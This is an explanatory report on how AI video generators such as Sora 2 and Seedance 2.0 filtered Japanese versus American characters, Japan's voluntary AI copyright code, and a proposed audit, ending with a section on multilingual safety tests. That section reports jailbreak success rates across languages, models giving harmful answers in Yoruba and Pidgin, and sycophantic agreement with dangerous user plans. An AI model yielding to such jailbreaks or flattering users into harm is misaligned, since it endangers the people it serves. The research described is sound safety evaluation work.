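The pressure is meant to come from customers. *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード* (渡邉, 2026), a lawyer's seminar notes on the August draft, warns companies that they can't ignore the code, because the public list shows business partners how each one has responded. This might influence a Japanese software company whose clients ask about copyright before they sign. It seems less likely to affect a video app with millions of individual users, few of whom will ever read the list.

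People disagreed during the consultation about whether a voluntary code was enough. It drew 2,161 submissions, according to the Cabinet Office's summary of public comments (2026). Some people wanted binding rules, and others wanted the government to start work on legislation if too many companies ignored the code. In *「生成 AI の適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（修文案）」に関する意見* (2026), BSA, an American software industry association, welcomed the explicit statement that the code is not binding. ABEJA and ten other Japanese companies (2026) complained that nothing in the EU's AI Act corresponds to principles 2 and 3, although the December 2025 draft had cited the Act as a reference. According to the minutes in the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026), officials revised the passage after such comparisons, partly because the code is soft law.

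### The first filings

The Cabinet Office began accepting filings on 26 October 2026, and Google, SB Intuitions, ABEJA, Truth-Science and By My Side Labs filed that day. OpenAI did not, though companies could file later. *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026) compared the five companies' disclosures.

Google provided the general outline under principle 1. It pointed to its published list of crawlers and to Google-Extended, a setting that lets website owners refuse the use of their content for training. It declined principles 2 and 3 on the ground that disclosure by web address did not reflect current technical reality. Google gave three reasons:

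1. A model is not a database and does not store the original data or web addresses.
2. Google has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it used a particular address in training.
3. Publishing such information could reveal trade secrets or security details.

Google's first reason does not really answer principle 2, because it deals only with the model. The principle concerns the training data, and a company can delete a web address from one without deleting it from the other. The second reason may well be true for a company that has combined and cleaned many collections over the years, but Google chose how to keep its records. It did not say when it might have a working system. The code expressly allows the third reason. The officials who keep the list do not review these explanations, so nobody has to judge whether they are good enough.

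SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer in the SoftBank group, accepted the code for its Sarashina3 models and other systems. It promises to tell owners and users whether a web address was in its training data or among its sources, as far as it considers reasonable given its records. It has also published an online request form and a policy on the scope and timing of its answers. So at least one developer believes it can answer such questions, although its promise leaves it plenty of room to refuse. A Japanese developer may also care more than a foreign one about its reputation with Japanese publishers.

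Nationality doesn't fully explain the difference, because ABEJA is also Japanese and declined both principles. It said it did not have the addresses its training data came from, and told people to search the public parts of the data.

In the Midjourney case, discovery will give the studios' lawyers far more information than a Japanese illustrator could request under principle 2. The lawyers must keep it confidential, but they can use it to argue their case.

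The AI Act offers a comparison closer to Google's own filing. It requires Google to publish a summary of its training content, and the Commission can fine Google if it doesn't. Google volunteered similar general information in Japan, although nobody there could fine it for refusing. It declined individual requests, but the EU doesn't require it to answer those either. Google may have given Japan what it already had to prepare for Europe, in which case Japanese rights-holders are benefiting from European enforcement.

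### Permissive training law as a choice

Japanese officials would say the country has not neglected its artists. The code's stated purpose is to balance AI progress with intellectual property protection. Kimi Onoda, the minister for intellectual property strategy, said she hoped safe use of AI would encourage further development. Article 30-4 also has a rationale. Copying a drawing to extract statistics does not replace a sale of the drawing, and the artist keeps her rights against any output that resembles it.

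A practical argument also supports the choice. A stricter Japanese rule would bind SB Intuitions in Tokyo but not a competitor training in Texas. Japanese artists would gain little, because American models would be trained on their work anyway, while Japanese developers would fall further behind. Britain's strict rule, for example, did not give Getty a usable claim over training that the company could not show had taken place in Britain.

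Japan has also shown it is willing to compel foreign developers when it considers a matter serious enough. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) reported that an earlier outline also covered foreign companies and limited penalties to those that fail to report or disobey an order. The government had decided three months earlier that its copyright code should have no penalties.

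I therefore think the charge of neglect is mostly wrong about the government's intentions. But the bargain behind Article 30-4 depends on artists being able to enforce their rights against outputs. An artist gets little from it if she cannot find out what a developer copied and could win only a small licence fee. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reports that some Japanese users doubt large foreign companies will follow a code that carries no penalties, and Google's filing gives some support to that doubt.

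### Text, remedies or power to enforce

Of the possible explanations, the text of the law is the worst match for the protection observed. British law on training is among the strictest of the six jurisdictions, yet it did not help Getty's claim over training. Ultraman comes from Japan, which has the most lenient training law, yet a claim over Ultraman succeeded in China. Laws on output are similar enough everywhere that Goku and Snow White should receive roughly equal protection, but Sora 2 did not treat them equally.

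Differences in remedies explain the protection somewhat better. Statutory damages in the United States give owners of registered works, including Disney, far more bargaining power than compensation in Japan gives any owner. But the size of the award doesn't explain the filters in the London and Guangzhou cases. Stability blocked Getty's prompts before any court had awarded anything, and the Guangzhou operator began filtering in a case worth $1,400. In both cases the owner wanted the outputs to stop, and blocking a few words was an easy way to comply.

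Protection most closely follows an owner's power to bring a developer before a court or regulator that the developer cannot ignore. American studios have this power over most large developers because those developers are also in the United States. Ultraman's licensee had it in China, and GEMA had it over OpenAI in Munich because OpenAI does business in Germany. The Principles Code gives Japanese owners no such power over Google, which declined the two principles that would have helped them most.

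This conclusion rests on a handful of cases, and lawsuits are a biased sample because owners sue over products that lack filters. Court records therefore show filters added after legal threats and leave out any that developers built voluntarily. Midjourney is also a clear counterexample, if the studios' allegations against it are true. The power to enforce seems to determine who can get a filter through legal action or the threat of it, but these cases don't establish that it determines whom developers protect from the start.

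## What happened to Japanese and American characters in Sora 2 and Seedance

When OpenAI released Sora 2 and ByteDance released the rival Seedance 2.0, nobody had sued either company over them. The launch versions therefore show whom each company protected before anyone pressured it over that product, and the later versions show who was able to get more protection.

### The launch of Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an app for sharing clips of up to ten seconds. Seetharaman and Chmielewski reported for Reuters that company officials described the opt-out rule as a continuation of their policy on still images. That policy had already caused controversy in March 2025, when users of ChatGPT's new image generator made many pictures in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli (The Express Tribune, 2025). OpenAI therefore knew six months before Sora 2 that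 its users liked imitating Japanese animation. Ghibli had not sued by the time Sora 2 came out, so OpenAI may have concluded that allowing this was fairly safe.

Before the launch, OpenAI alerted talent agencies and studios to the rule over about a week, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's New Video Generator Would Require Copyright Owners to Opt Out* (2025). Seetharaman and Chmielewski mention talks with various copyright holders over several weeks. Neither report names a Japanese company. Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out*, citing The Hollywood Reporter, says that OpenAI told some Hollywood owners they would have to opt out and told others the opposite.

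Disney had opted out by launch day, and users soon found that they could not generate its characters Spider-Man or Darth Vader, according to eWeek. ITmedia likewise got a warning for "Snow White". Meanwhile, a video that went viral in Japan combined Sora clips of Naruto, Tokyo Ghoul and Ghibli's *Spirited Away*, Automaton reported. Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer and member of Japan's House of Representatives, tried Sora 2 and called it a serious legal and political problem. He also wondered why Disney and Marvel characters couldn't be displayed.

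Disney owns Marvel, so Shiozaki compared one American company with the whole of Japan. The comparison looks different when other American owners are included, because users generated Rick and Morty and SpongeBob as well as Dragon Ball Z, according to Cartoon Brew.

| Character or series | Main owners | Country | Known to have opted out before launch? | Sora 2 in its first days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
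| Snow White, Spider-Man, Darth Vader | Disney | United States | Yes | Refused |
| SpongeBob | Paramount | United States | No | Generated |
| Rick and Morty | Warner Bros. | United States | No | Generated |
| Mario | Nintendo | Japan | No | Generated |
| Pikachu | Nintendo and partners | Japan | No | Generated |
| Dragon Ball | Shueisha, Toei Animation and others | Japan | No | Generated |
| Demon Slayer | Shueisha, Aniplex and others | Japan | No | Prompt accepted |

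In this small sample, whether a rights-holder opted out predicts the result better than its nationality or its willingness to sue. Warner Bros. had sued Midjourney weeks earlier, and Nintendo is known for pursuing infringers, yet Sora 2 generated Rick and Morty and Mario. If OpenAI had blocked characters owned by the companies most dangerous to it in court, it would have blocked these too.

Warner Bros. also rejected the opt-out rule, telling OpenAI that owners do not have to opt out to be protected. This position is legally sound, but under an opt-out policy characters stay available unless their owner opts out. Disney got its characters removed from the app by opting out, which copyright law did not require it to do.

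Legal exposure may still have influenced OpenAI's earlier decision about whom to warn. Talent agencies and studios are the most likely plaintiffs in an American court, but they are also possible business partners, so revenue could explain the choice equally well. A publisher in Tokyo that learned of the rule on launch day had no chance to opt out in advance.

Missing training data is not a plausible cause here, because Sora 2 produced recognisable clips of Japanese characters and so must have learned what they looked like. The filter's list of names may well have been incomplete. But if OpenAI mainly added names when owners asked it to, the opt-out rule caused the gaps, and more Japanese data would not have helped.

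### The change of policy in October

On 3 October, three days after the launch, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in *Sora update #1* to give owners more control over their characters. He said the new arrangement would be similar to the opt-in rule that Sora already applied to real people's likenesses, with extra controls for character owners. He also promised to share some revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear. He said OpenAI wanted to apply the same standard to everyone, but warned that some clips would still get through.

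Altman named only one country, Japan. He praised "the remarkable creative output of Japan" and said OpenAI was struck by how deeply users connected with Japanese content, which it could presumably see in what they were generating. By then at the latest, OpenAI knew that Japanese characters were a large part of the app's appeal, so any later failure to protect them could not have been an oversight.

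Altman announced the change on 3 October, three days before the best-known public complaints. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, issued its statement on Sora 2 on 6 October, according to the list in its *Defending Creators*. Japan's Cabinet Office made its first request to OpenAI the same day, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). These complaints came too late to have caused the change, but private ones could have, since studios and agencies were already telling clients to opt out and lawyers were predicting lawsuits. Altman had apparently not expected the dispute, according to Field's *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (2025).

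The speed of the change is evidence for the legal exposure explanation and against the data coverage one. Within about a week of the launch, users were complaining that Sora refused nearly everything. OpenAI could hardly have collected and labelled pictures of thousands of characters in that time, so it probably already had filters that it could have set more strictly from the start. Revenue may explain why it didn't. The app reached the top of Apple's App Store in those first days, helped by clips of famous characters, and stricter filters would probably have attracted fewer users.

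It is less clear whether Japanese owners got the same new rule as Disney. On 10 October, a week after Altman had written of something like opt-in, Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister for intellectual property strategy, made a statement about OpenAI's plans. Digital Policy Alert's *Minister of State for Intellectual Property Strategy released statement on OpenAI's Sora2* summarises those plans as an opt-out system for owners, stronger filters and more openness about training data. Two days later the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, said on television that the government had asked OpenAI to switch from opt-out to opt-in and wanted a way for owners to be paid (The Japan Times, 2025). Either OpenAI had not yet changed the rule in practice, or the Japanese government had not understood the change.

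Taira said OpenAI had complied with one of the government's requests, which was for a way to have clips deleted. This is the clearest concession Japan announced, but it may have been small, because OpenAI already accepted takedown requests through a form when Sora 2 launched. The Japanese government might have obtained a better form, or only a promise to honour the existing one.

The government had little to threaten OpenAI with. Officials hinted that they might use the AI Promotion Act if OpenAI did not cooperate voluntarily, according to Hypebeast's *Irreplaceable Treasures* (2025). *Japan sends warning to OpenAI over Sora 2 anime videos* (Busby, 2025) identifies Article 16 as the provision they might use. That article lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise the companies involved, but the act had no fines at the time. If OpenAI took the request seriously, it was more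 likely concerned about its reputation and its business in Japan than about a penalty.

### CODA's letter and Disney's licence

Japanese companies acted together through a trade body, the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), which began in 2002 at the government's suggestion and mostly fights piracy abroad. On 27 October 2025, it wrote to OpenAI on behalf of 36 companies, according to GamesRadar's *Studio Ghibli, Square Enix, Bandai Namco and more Japanese companies*. CODA (2025) asked OpenAI not to train on members' works without permission and to "respond sincerely" when members complained about Sora's videos.

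Because many Sora videos closely resembled Japanese works, CODA inferred that OpenAI had trained on those works. CODA considers that when a model reproduces specific works, copying them for training may itself infringe copyright, despite the broad permission in Article 30-4. It also rejected opt-out, for much the same reason as Warner Bros.

CODA's letter contained no deadline, demand for money or explicit threat to sue. CODA may have thought a polite letter was more likely to get a reply, and its members could still have sought an injunction and compensation in Tokyo, though not American-style statutory damages. But an OpenAI lawyer comparing the letter with the complaint in the Midjourney case would easily have seen that the owners who sued Midjourney were the greater legal threat.

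CODA's *Receipt of Report from OpenAI Regarding the Termination of the “Sora2” Service* (2026) reports that the association kept sending OpenAI information about infringements and that the two held discussions. The document doesn't mention any payment or any promise to stop training on members' works.

On 11 December 2025, about six weeks after CODA's letter, Disney announced a three-year licence allowing Sora to use more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters. Disney said it would also stream a selection of users' clips on Disney+, buy OpenAI's services for its own products and staff, and invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

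Disney's licence to OpenAI supports the legal-exposure and revenue explanations about equally. Disney had shown that it would sue an AI company, and OpenAI needed permission if it wanted Darth Vader in its app. But Disney also invested in OpenAI, which would be an odd result if the deal came only from a legal threat. Disney was valuable to OpenAI as an investor, a customer and a supplier of popular characters.

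A Japanese company with equally popular characters could have offered some of what Disney did. Altman had promised to share revenue with any owner who wanted to take part, and his remarks suggest that Japanese characters were valuable to the app. Yet no comparable licence with a Japanese owner seems to have become public before Sora closed. Nintendo or Shueisha may not have wanted one. Dragon Ball's rights are also divided among several companies, so OpenAI would have had to satisfy all of them, whereas Disney could license characters from four of its brands in one agreement.

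OpenAI told CODA on 27 March 2026 that it was ending Sora 2, both as an app and as a service for other developers. The product has been unavailable since 26 April, according to OpenAI. CODA called the decision "a milestone" in its efforts, but this doesn't show that CODA caused it. Altman had written in October that people were generating far more videos than OpenAI expected and that the company would somehow have to make money from them. The cost of running Sora might have been reason enough to close it. OpenAI had also licensed Disney's characters for Sora, and the closure came less than five months into that three-year agreement.

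### Seedance 2.0 and the first letters

Two months before Sora shut down, many of the same rights-holders were complaining about ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. It launched Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026. One widely shared clip showed Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, and others used characters from Marvel and Star Wars. The MPA issued a public statement the same day.

Seedance 2.0 accepts pictures and videos as well as text, so its outputs are weaker evidence of what it was trained on than Sora 2's were. If a user uploads a photograph of Ultraman and asks for a fight scene, the generator can copy his costume from the photograph even if he never appeared in its training data. A blocklist of names would not prevent this, because the user need not type his name. The developer has to check the uploaded image, the finished video or both, using a model that can recognise the character.

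Disney took the first formal step by sending ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). Such a letter is a demand to stop and usually precedes a lawsuit. Paramount sent one too. By 16 February, ByteDance was promising better safeguards, according to Belanger's (2026) *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”*. Warner Bros., Netflix and Sony also sent warnings, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA*.

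Japan's government responded almost as quickly. On 13 February Kimi Onoda, who had succeeded Kiuchi as minister for intellectual property strategy, said that the unauthorised use of existing works "cannot be overlooked". Jiji Press' *Japan Minister Onoda Raps ByteDance’s New AI Video Model* (2026) mentions a clip in which Ultraman fights the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. According to Jiji, the government planned to find out what was happening and work with ByteDance on improvements. Kwaak (2026), in *ByteDance faces Japan scrutiny over AI clips using copyrighted characters*, describes a firmer response, in which the government directed ByteDance to act on illegal content.

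Ultraman's case suggests that a court ruling is not always enough to protect a character. In 2024, Chinese courts ruled against two Chinese companies over AI pictures of him. ByteDance's lawyers therefore had good reason to know that he was protected in China, but the company still launched a generator that could depict him. The damages in those cases came to a few thousand dollars, perhaps too little to deter a company of ByteDance's size.

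ByteDance introduced its first restrictions within three days. Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's Chinese video app Douyin, said on 15 February that Seedance would temporarily stop generating realistic human faces and protected characters. That date comes from an AI-generated timeline accompanying Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026), so it is less reliable than Caixin's own reporting. According to the same timeline, Onoda confirmed on 26 February that the authorities had asked ByteDance to adjust the model.

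Observers disagree about who prompted the changes. Belanger attributes them to a backlash from Hollywood. Shinzo, in *ByteDance limits Seedance 2.0 after Japanese pressure*, a post on a Brazilian anime site, gives Japan much of the credit, particularly the anime industry association NAFCA. The complaints arrived too close together to separate their effects. The restriction Li announced also did not distinguish between American and Japanese characters. Someone could have checked whether ByteDance applied it equally to both by repeating ITmedia's trial before and after 15 February.

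On 20 February, the MPA then sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of "pervasive and widespread infringement", the MPA's first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios (2026). The MPA's complaint covered both the videos and ByteDance's alleged use of studio films for training.

On 16 March, Caixin confirmed with people close to ByteDance that the company had paused the global release of Seedance 2.0. In a letter dated 17 March, US senators Peter Welch and Marsha Blackburn demanded that ByteDance shut the model down (Office of Senator Peter Welch, *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*, 2026). The pause came first, so the letter cannot have caused it.

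The pause did not apply in China, where ByteDance's cloud division had begun charging for the model on 4 March and makers of short dramas were keen customers. On paper, Chinese law protects Disney's characters as well as American law does, but the cost of losing a case differs, and perhaps so does Disney's willingness to fight one in Beijing. Legal exposure explains the pause's limits better than a general commitment by ByteDance to respect copyright does. The company may also have wanted to avoid another political dispute in the United States, where it had recently put TikTok's business into a joint venture.

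After the pause, ByteDance brought Seedance 2.0 to paying users of its video editor CapCut. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists Southeast Asia, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East among the regions, and Japan and the United States followed. CapCut blocked real faces and copyrighted characters in images that users uploaded. ByteDance added this safeguard where Seedance most needed one, before it had any agreement with the studios.

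### The memorandum of August 2026

On 17 August 2026 ByteDance and the MPA signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of shared intentions that usually can't be enforced as a contract. It covers Seedance and the image generator Seedream wherever ByteDance offers them, including in TikTok, its American joint venture, CapCut and the creative app Dreamina. According to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), the two sides want to maintain strong guardrails worldwide and will keep working on them together. By then ByteDance had released Seedance 2.5, which it said had stronger protections.

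The MPA and ByteDance did not publish the details of their memorandum, according to Knapp's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (2026). Outsiders therefore don't know which characters the filters cover, how similar a video must be before ByteDance blocks it, or what happens if the filters fail. The MPA says that ByteDance took its feedback and added guardrails, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026). The Next Web points out that the memorandum answers the complaint about videos much more fully than the one about training, and that the studios are not obviously getting any money.

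Still, the studios got a lot without suing: a named counterpart at ByteDance and a written commitment that it would keep strengthening its safeguards. The Next Web thinks they chose to negotiate because ByteDance is hard to reach through American courts. In May, though, a judge had refused to dismiss the studios' claims against MiniMax, another Chinese video developer. ByteDance has a much larger American business than MiniMax, so the ruling probably strengthened the studios' position in the three months before they signed.

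No Japanese, Korean or Chinese rights-holders' group is publicly known to have obtained an equivalent. In Japan, the government has made requests to ByteDance, and CODA is starting to investigate AI services for the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. In April, CODA told a government panel that the current infringements came from overseas companies and that it doubted these companies would follow a code that was not legally binding. It feared that honest developers would lose out to those that ignored the rules.

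Chinese rights-holders may have less need for a memorandum, since they can sue ByteDance at home. In 2022 a court in Xi'an ordered Douyin to pay Tencent more than 30 million yuan over users' clips from a single drama series. ByteDance could also have an unannounced private agreement with a Chinese or Japanese studio. The MPA had a reason to publicise its own agreement, because it can now present the deal to other developers as a model.

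MPA members also own foreign works. Netflix, a member, owns *Squid Game*, a series that Koreans wrote, directed and starred in. If ByteDance built its filters from lists that MPA members supplied, those lists probably include *Squid Game* but may not include a drama whose rights a Korean broadcaster kept. A Korean work can therefore get the same protection as a Hollywood one, but its makers may have to give up the rights first.

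Digital Today lists Sony among the studios that the MPA represents, and Sony's Japanese subsidiary Aniplex is a member of CODA, according to Busby (2025), in *Japan’s biggest gaming and anime companies fight back against OpenAI’s Sora 2*. Aniplex co-produces *Demon Slayer*, one of the two Japanese series that Sora 2 accepted in ITmedia's trial. Sony's size and its Hollywood lawyers therefore did not protect that series at Sora's launch. The parties to the memorandum have not said whether "members" includes a member's sister companies in Tokyo, so it is unclear whether the memorandum protects the series now.

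The memorandum's effect on other rights-holders depends on how ByteDance's filter works. A filter meant to protect Iron Man would also protect Goku if it recognises any well-known fictional character, but not if it only checks against a list of titles from seven or eight studios.

Government pressure appears to have influenced both companies somewhat, since OpenAI agreed to the request about deleting clips and ByteDance made changes while Japanese officials were asking for them. But Japan's requests led to changes that the companies could define themselves, whereas Disney obtained a licence and the MPA a signed memorandum. This difference is consistent with an explanation based on legal exposure, though Disney and the other studios also had something to offer. Neither episode gives much support to the idea that the developers were following their own values, because both launched products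 that readily imitated famous works and restricted them after objections.

### An audit with matched characters

These episodes involve a few famous characters, and several causes acted at once. Researchers could separate the causes better by auditing products that are still available, such as Seedance 2.5. They would compare characters that are equally well known online but whose owners differ in country and readiness to sue.

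Suppose the researchers choose 160 owners, half American and half Japanese. Within each half, 40 have filed a copyright suit in an American federal court in the past ten years and 40 have not. The researchers can check this in public court records instead of relying on reputation. They take one character from each owner. Sixty Disney characters would add little, because Disney's lawyers may have dealt with all of them in one negotiation.

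They then match the characters across the four groups by the number of captioned pictures online, and test whether an open model without filters can draw each one. This removes characters that a product might fail to draw only because it never learned them. They should also match, or at least record, registration with the U.S. Copyright Office, since it affects what an owner can win in a lawsuit.

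For each character, the researchers request a short video in three ways: by English name, by original name and by a description without a name. They make each request ten times, for 4,800 requests in all. They also test another 40 characters, all in the public domain, such as Sherlock Holmes and the Monkey King, to measure how often the product refuses requests it could safely accept. The block rate is the share of characters for which the product refuses the request or withholds the video most of the time.

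The numbers in this table are invented. The first three columns of figures show what the audit might find if a single cause decided everything, and the last shows what it might find with a more realistic mixture of causes.

| Owner | Legal exposure | Filter lists from English-language catalogues | Pressure from Japan's government | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, has sued | 80% | 75% | 30% | 85% |
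| American, has not sued | 30% | 75% | 30% | 60% |
| Japanese, has sued | 80% | 35% | 75% | 55% |
| Japanese, has not sued | 30% | 35% | 75% | 20% |

In the mixture, owners who have sued get more blocking than those who haven't, by 25 percentage points among Americans and 35 among Japanese, an average of 30. American owners get more blocking than Japanese ones, by 30 points among those who have sued and 40 among those who haven't, an average of 35. With 40 characters in each group, chance could move either average up or down by about 14 points, so the audit could detect effects of 30 or 35 points but would probably miss one of 10.

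An advantage for American owners could have several causes. The developer might have used English-language catalogues, warned American companies first or cared more about them. To test the catalogue explanation, the researchers could compare Japanese characters that have an official English release with those that don't. If catalogues are the cause, characters with an English release should be protected nearly as well as American ones. The researchers should also ask owners whether they have opted out or complained, because otherwise they might mistake the work of an efficient legal department for favourable treatment by the developer.

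Licensed characters need to be treated separately in audits. If someone had audited Sora after Disney's licence took effect, Sora might have generated Darth Vader on request. Counting only blocked requests would then have made it look as if Disney had lost protection, when it had agreed to the use.

Sony owns both Sony Pictures and the anime company Aniplex. The researchers could request characters from Sony Pictures' *Hotel Transylvania* and from Aniplex's anime, matched for popularity. If a product blocked the American characters much more often, the parent company's wealth would not explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases. The comparison is imperfect because Aniplex usually shares its rights with a publisher and other partners.

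Finally, the researchers should repeat the requests every month and from accounts in several countries. If blocking increased sharply just after a studio sent a letter, that would suggest legal exposure was the cause, especially if only that studio's characters were affected. If Japanese characters became harder to generate only for users in Japan, government pressure would be the more likely cause. CODA's investigation for the Japanese ministry could collect much of this evidence, but only if it also tests American characters.

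## How much safety differs between languages

The first studies of the cross-lingual safety gap, in 2023, found that chat models refused far less often in low-resource languages than in English. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one of these studies, by Deng and co-authors, ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced harmful output about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so later tests are a better guide to the size of the gap today.

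### The joint test in ten languages

Singapore's government institute led a joint test with government institutes from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain, and Vij and colleagues published the results in January 2026. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. Both models date from 2024 and the testing ran up to February 2025, so the results describe much older models than the publication date suggests.

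The full set had 699 prompts: 251 for jailbreaking, 148 for privacy, and 100 each for violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Jailbreaking here meant trying to make a model override its earlier instructions, for example to reveal a password. Tests in some languages used only part of the set, and the Canadian team used 148 prompts in Cantonese. A third language model graded the responses, then human annotators checked the grades and overruled the model where they disagreed. A response was acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm.

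On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues call them Model A and Model B without saying which is which. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result, a much smaller gap than the 2023 studies found.

The categories differed more than these averages suggest. Both models were weakest on jailbreaking, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. Japan's institute also tested jailbreaking itself. Against one model, the attacks succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other, 33% and 23%. The Korean team found 127 cases in which an attack worked in either Korean or English but not both. In 98 of them, it worked in Korean.

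The pattern reversed for privacy, where English scored about 8 points below the best other language for Model A and about 14 points below it for Model B. In English, the models often warned about privacy and then helped anyway.

The two models also differed sharply from each other in some languages. In Kiswahili they were up to 31 percentage points apart on the same category, so a Kiswahili speaker's protection depended heavily on which model she used. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar spread among seven open models, whose average rates of unsafe responses in low-resource languages ranged from 1.2% to 37.2%. A single figure for the cross-lingual safety gap therefore means very little without the name of the model.

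### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Kiswahili was the only African language in the joint test. In October 2026, Anyanwu and colleagues published a test in two Nigerian languages: Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. They assembled 400 harmful requests in English, more than half of which they wrote specifically for Nigeria. A linguist corrected machine translations into Yoruba, and a Pidgin speaker translated the requests into Pidgin from scratch. Native speakers then graded a sample of 2,160 responses from six models, with 120 for each model in each language. These models were also older. The newest, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, came out in April 2025.

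Anyanwu and colleagues measure the gap by subtraction:

gap = unsafe rate in the other language − unsafe rate in English

The unsafe rate is the share of all requests that got a harmful response, so refusals count as safe. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini had an unsafe rate of 0.18 in English (about 22 of 120 sampled responses) and 0.41 in Yoruba (about 49 of 120), a gap of 0.23. With samples this small, chance could move the gap by about 0.11 in either direction, so it is very probably real but could be half as large.

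Most of the 0.23 rise in the unsafe rate from English to Yoruba came from fewer refusals. GPT-4o Mini refused 47% of the requests in English and 1% in Yoruba. Among the requests it did not refuse, the share that got harmful responses rose only from 0.34 to 0.41. If that share had stayed at 0.34, the drop in refusals alone would still have raised the unsafe rate from 0.18 to about 0.34, or roughly 0.16 of the 0.23.

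| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Yoruba | Gap, Yoruba | Requests understood, Yoruba | Unsafe, Pidgin | Gap, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.18 | 0.41 | +0.23 | 0.72 | 0.23 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16 | 0.31 | +0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 | +0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.92 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.13 | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.28 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.11 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.46 | +0.12 |
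| Aya 101 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.35 | 0.28 | 0.48 | −0.12 |

Four of the six models appear to be safer in Yoruba than in English. For three of them, this is mostly because they fail to understand the requests, and a model can't do much harm with a request it doesn't understand. Qwen3 32B understood 99% of the English requests but only 8% of the Yoruba ones, which is about ten responses in the sample. About one Yoruba response was harmful, or roughly one in ten of the requests it understood, compared with one in eight in English, so there is no sign that it was really safer in Yoruba.

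Llama 3.3 70B may have been much less safe in Yoruba than its gap of 0.15 suggests. It understood 31% of the Yoruba requests, and 31% of its responses were harmful. If these were largely the same responses, then nearly every time it understood a request, its response was harmful. More of Llama 3.1 8B's Yoruba responses were harmful (11%) than showed any understanding (8%). It sometimes just repeated the prompt, and the annotators may have counted a repeated ethnic insult as harmful.

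The comprehension scores are rough. Annotators scored GPT-4o Mini as understanding 50% of the requests in English and 72% in Yoruba, which can't be right. The model refused nearly half of the English requests, and the annotators probably counted many of those refusals as failures to understand.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is the only model whose good result in Yoruba is credible, because it understood 92% of the requests. It refused fewer requests in Yoruba than in English (55% against 69%) but also gave fewer harmful responses, so a lower refusal rate in a language does not necessarily mean more harmful responses.

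If poor comprehension of a language can hide a model's lack of safeguards, improving that comprehension can make the model look less safe. A developer that improved its model's Yoruba without teaching it to refuse in Yoruba would move it from Qwen3's position in the table towards GPT-4o Mini's. The unsafe rate would rise even though the safeguards were already missing.

### Sycophancy

Anyanwu and colleagues asked for harmful things outright. A model can also do harm by agreeing with a user who is wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. Shah and colleagues measured this tendency in June 2026 with their pairs of fixed replies. Since the models wrote nothing, garbled answers could not distort the result.

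Llama 3.1 8B preferred to agree 24.1% of the time in high-resource languages, 31.5% in low-resource ones and 35.2% in the five languages almost absent from its instruction training. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 28.0%, 52.8% and 57.2%. Sarvam-M's rate was slightly lower in low-resource languages (19.5%) than in high-resource ones (20.5%), but it was 56.8% in the last group.

Much of the apparent rise in agreement could be guessing, because a model that chose replies at random would agree half the time, and four of the six models scored between 45% and 57% in the last group. Guessing alone doesn't explain why several models agreed more than 70% of the time on dangerous subjects in languages such as Khmer and Lao, though a preference for the wording of one of the fixed replies could be part of the reason. Whether a model is guessing may not matter much to users, since a chatbot that endorses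 dangerous plans at random is also unsafe.

Shah and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models this way, because their developers do not release the full probabilities the method requires.

### Recent commercial models

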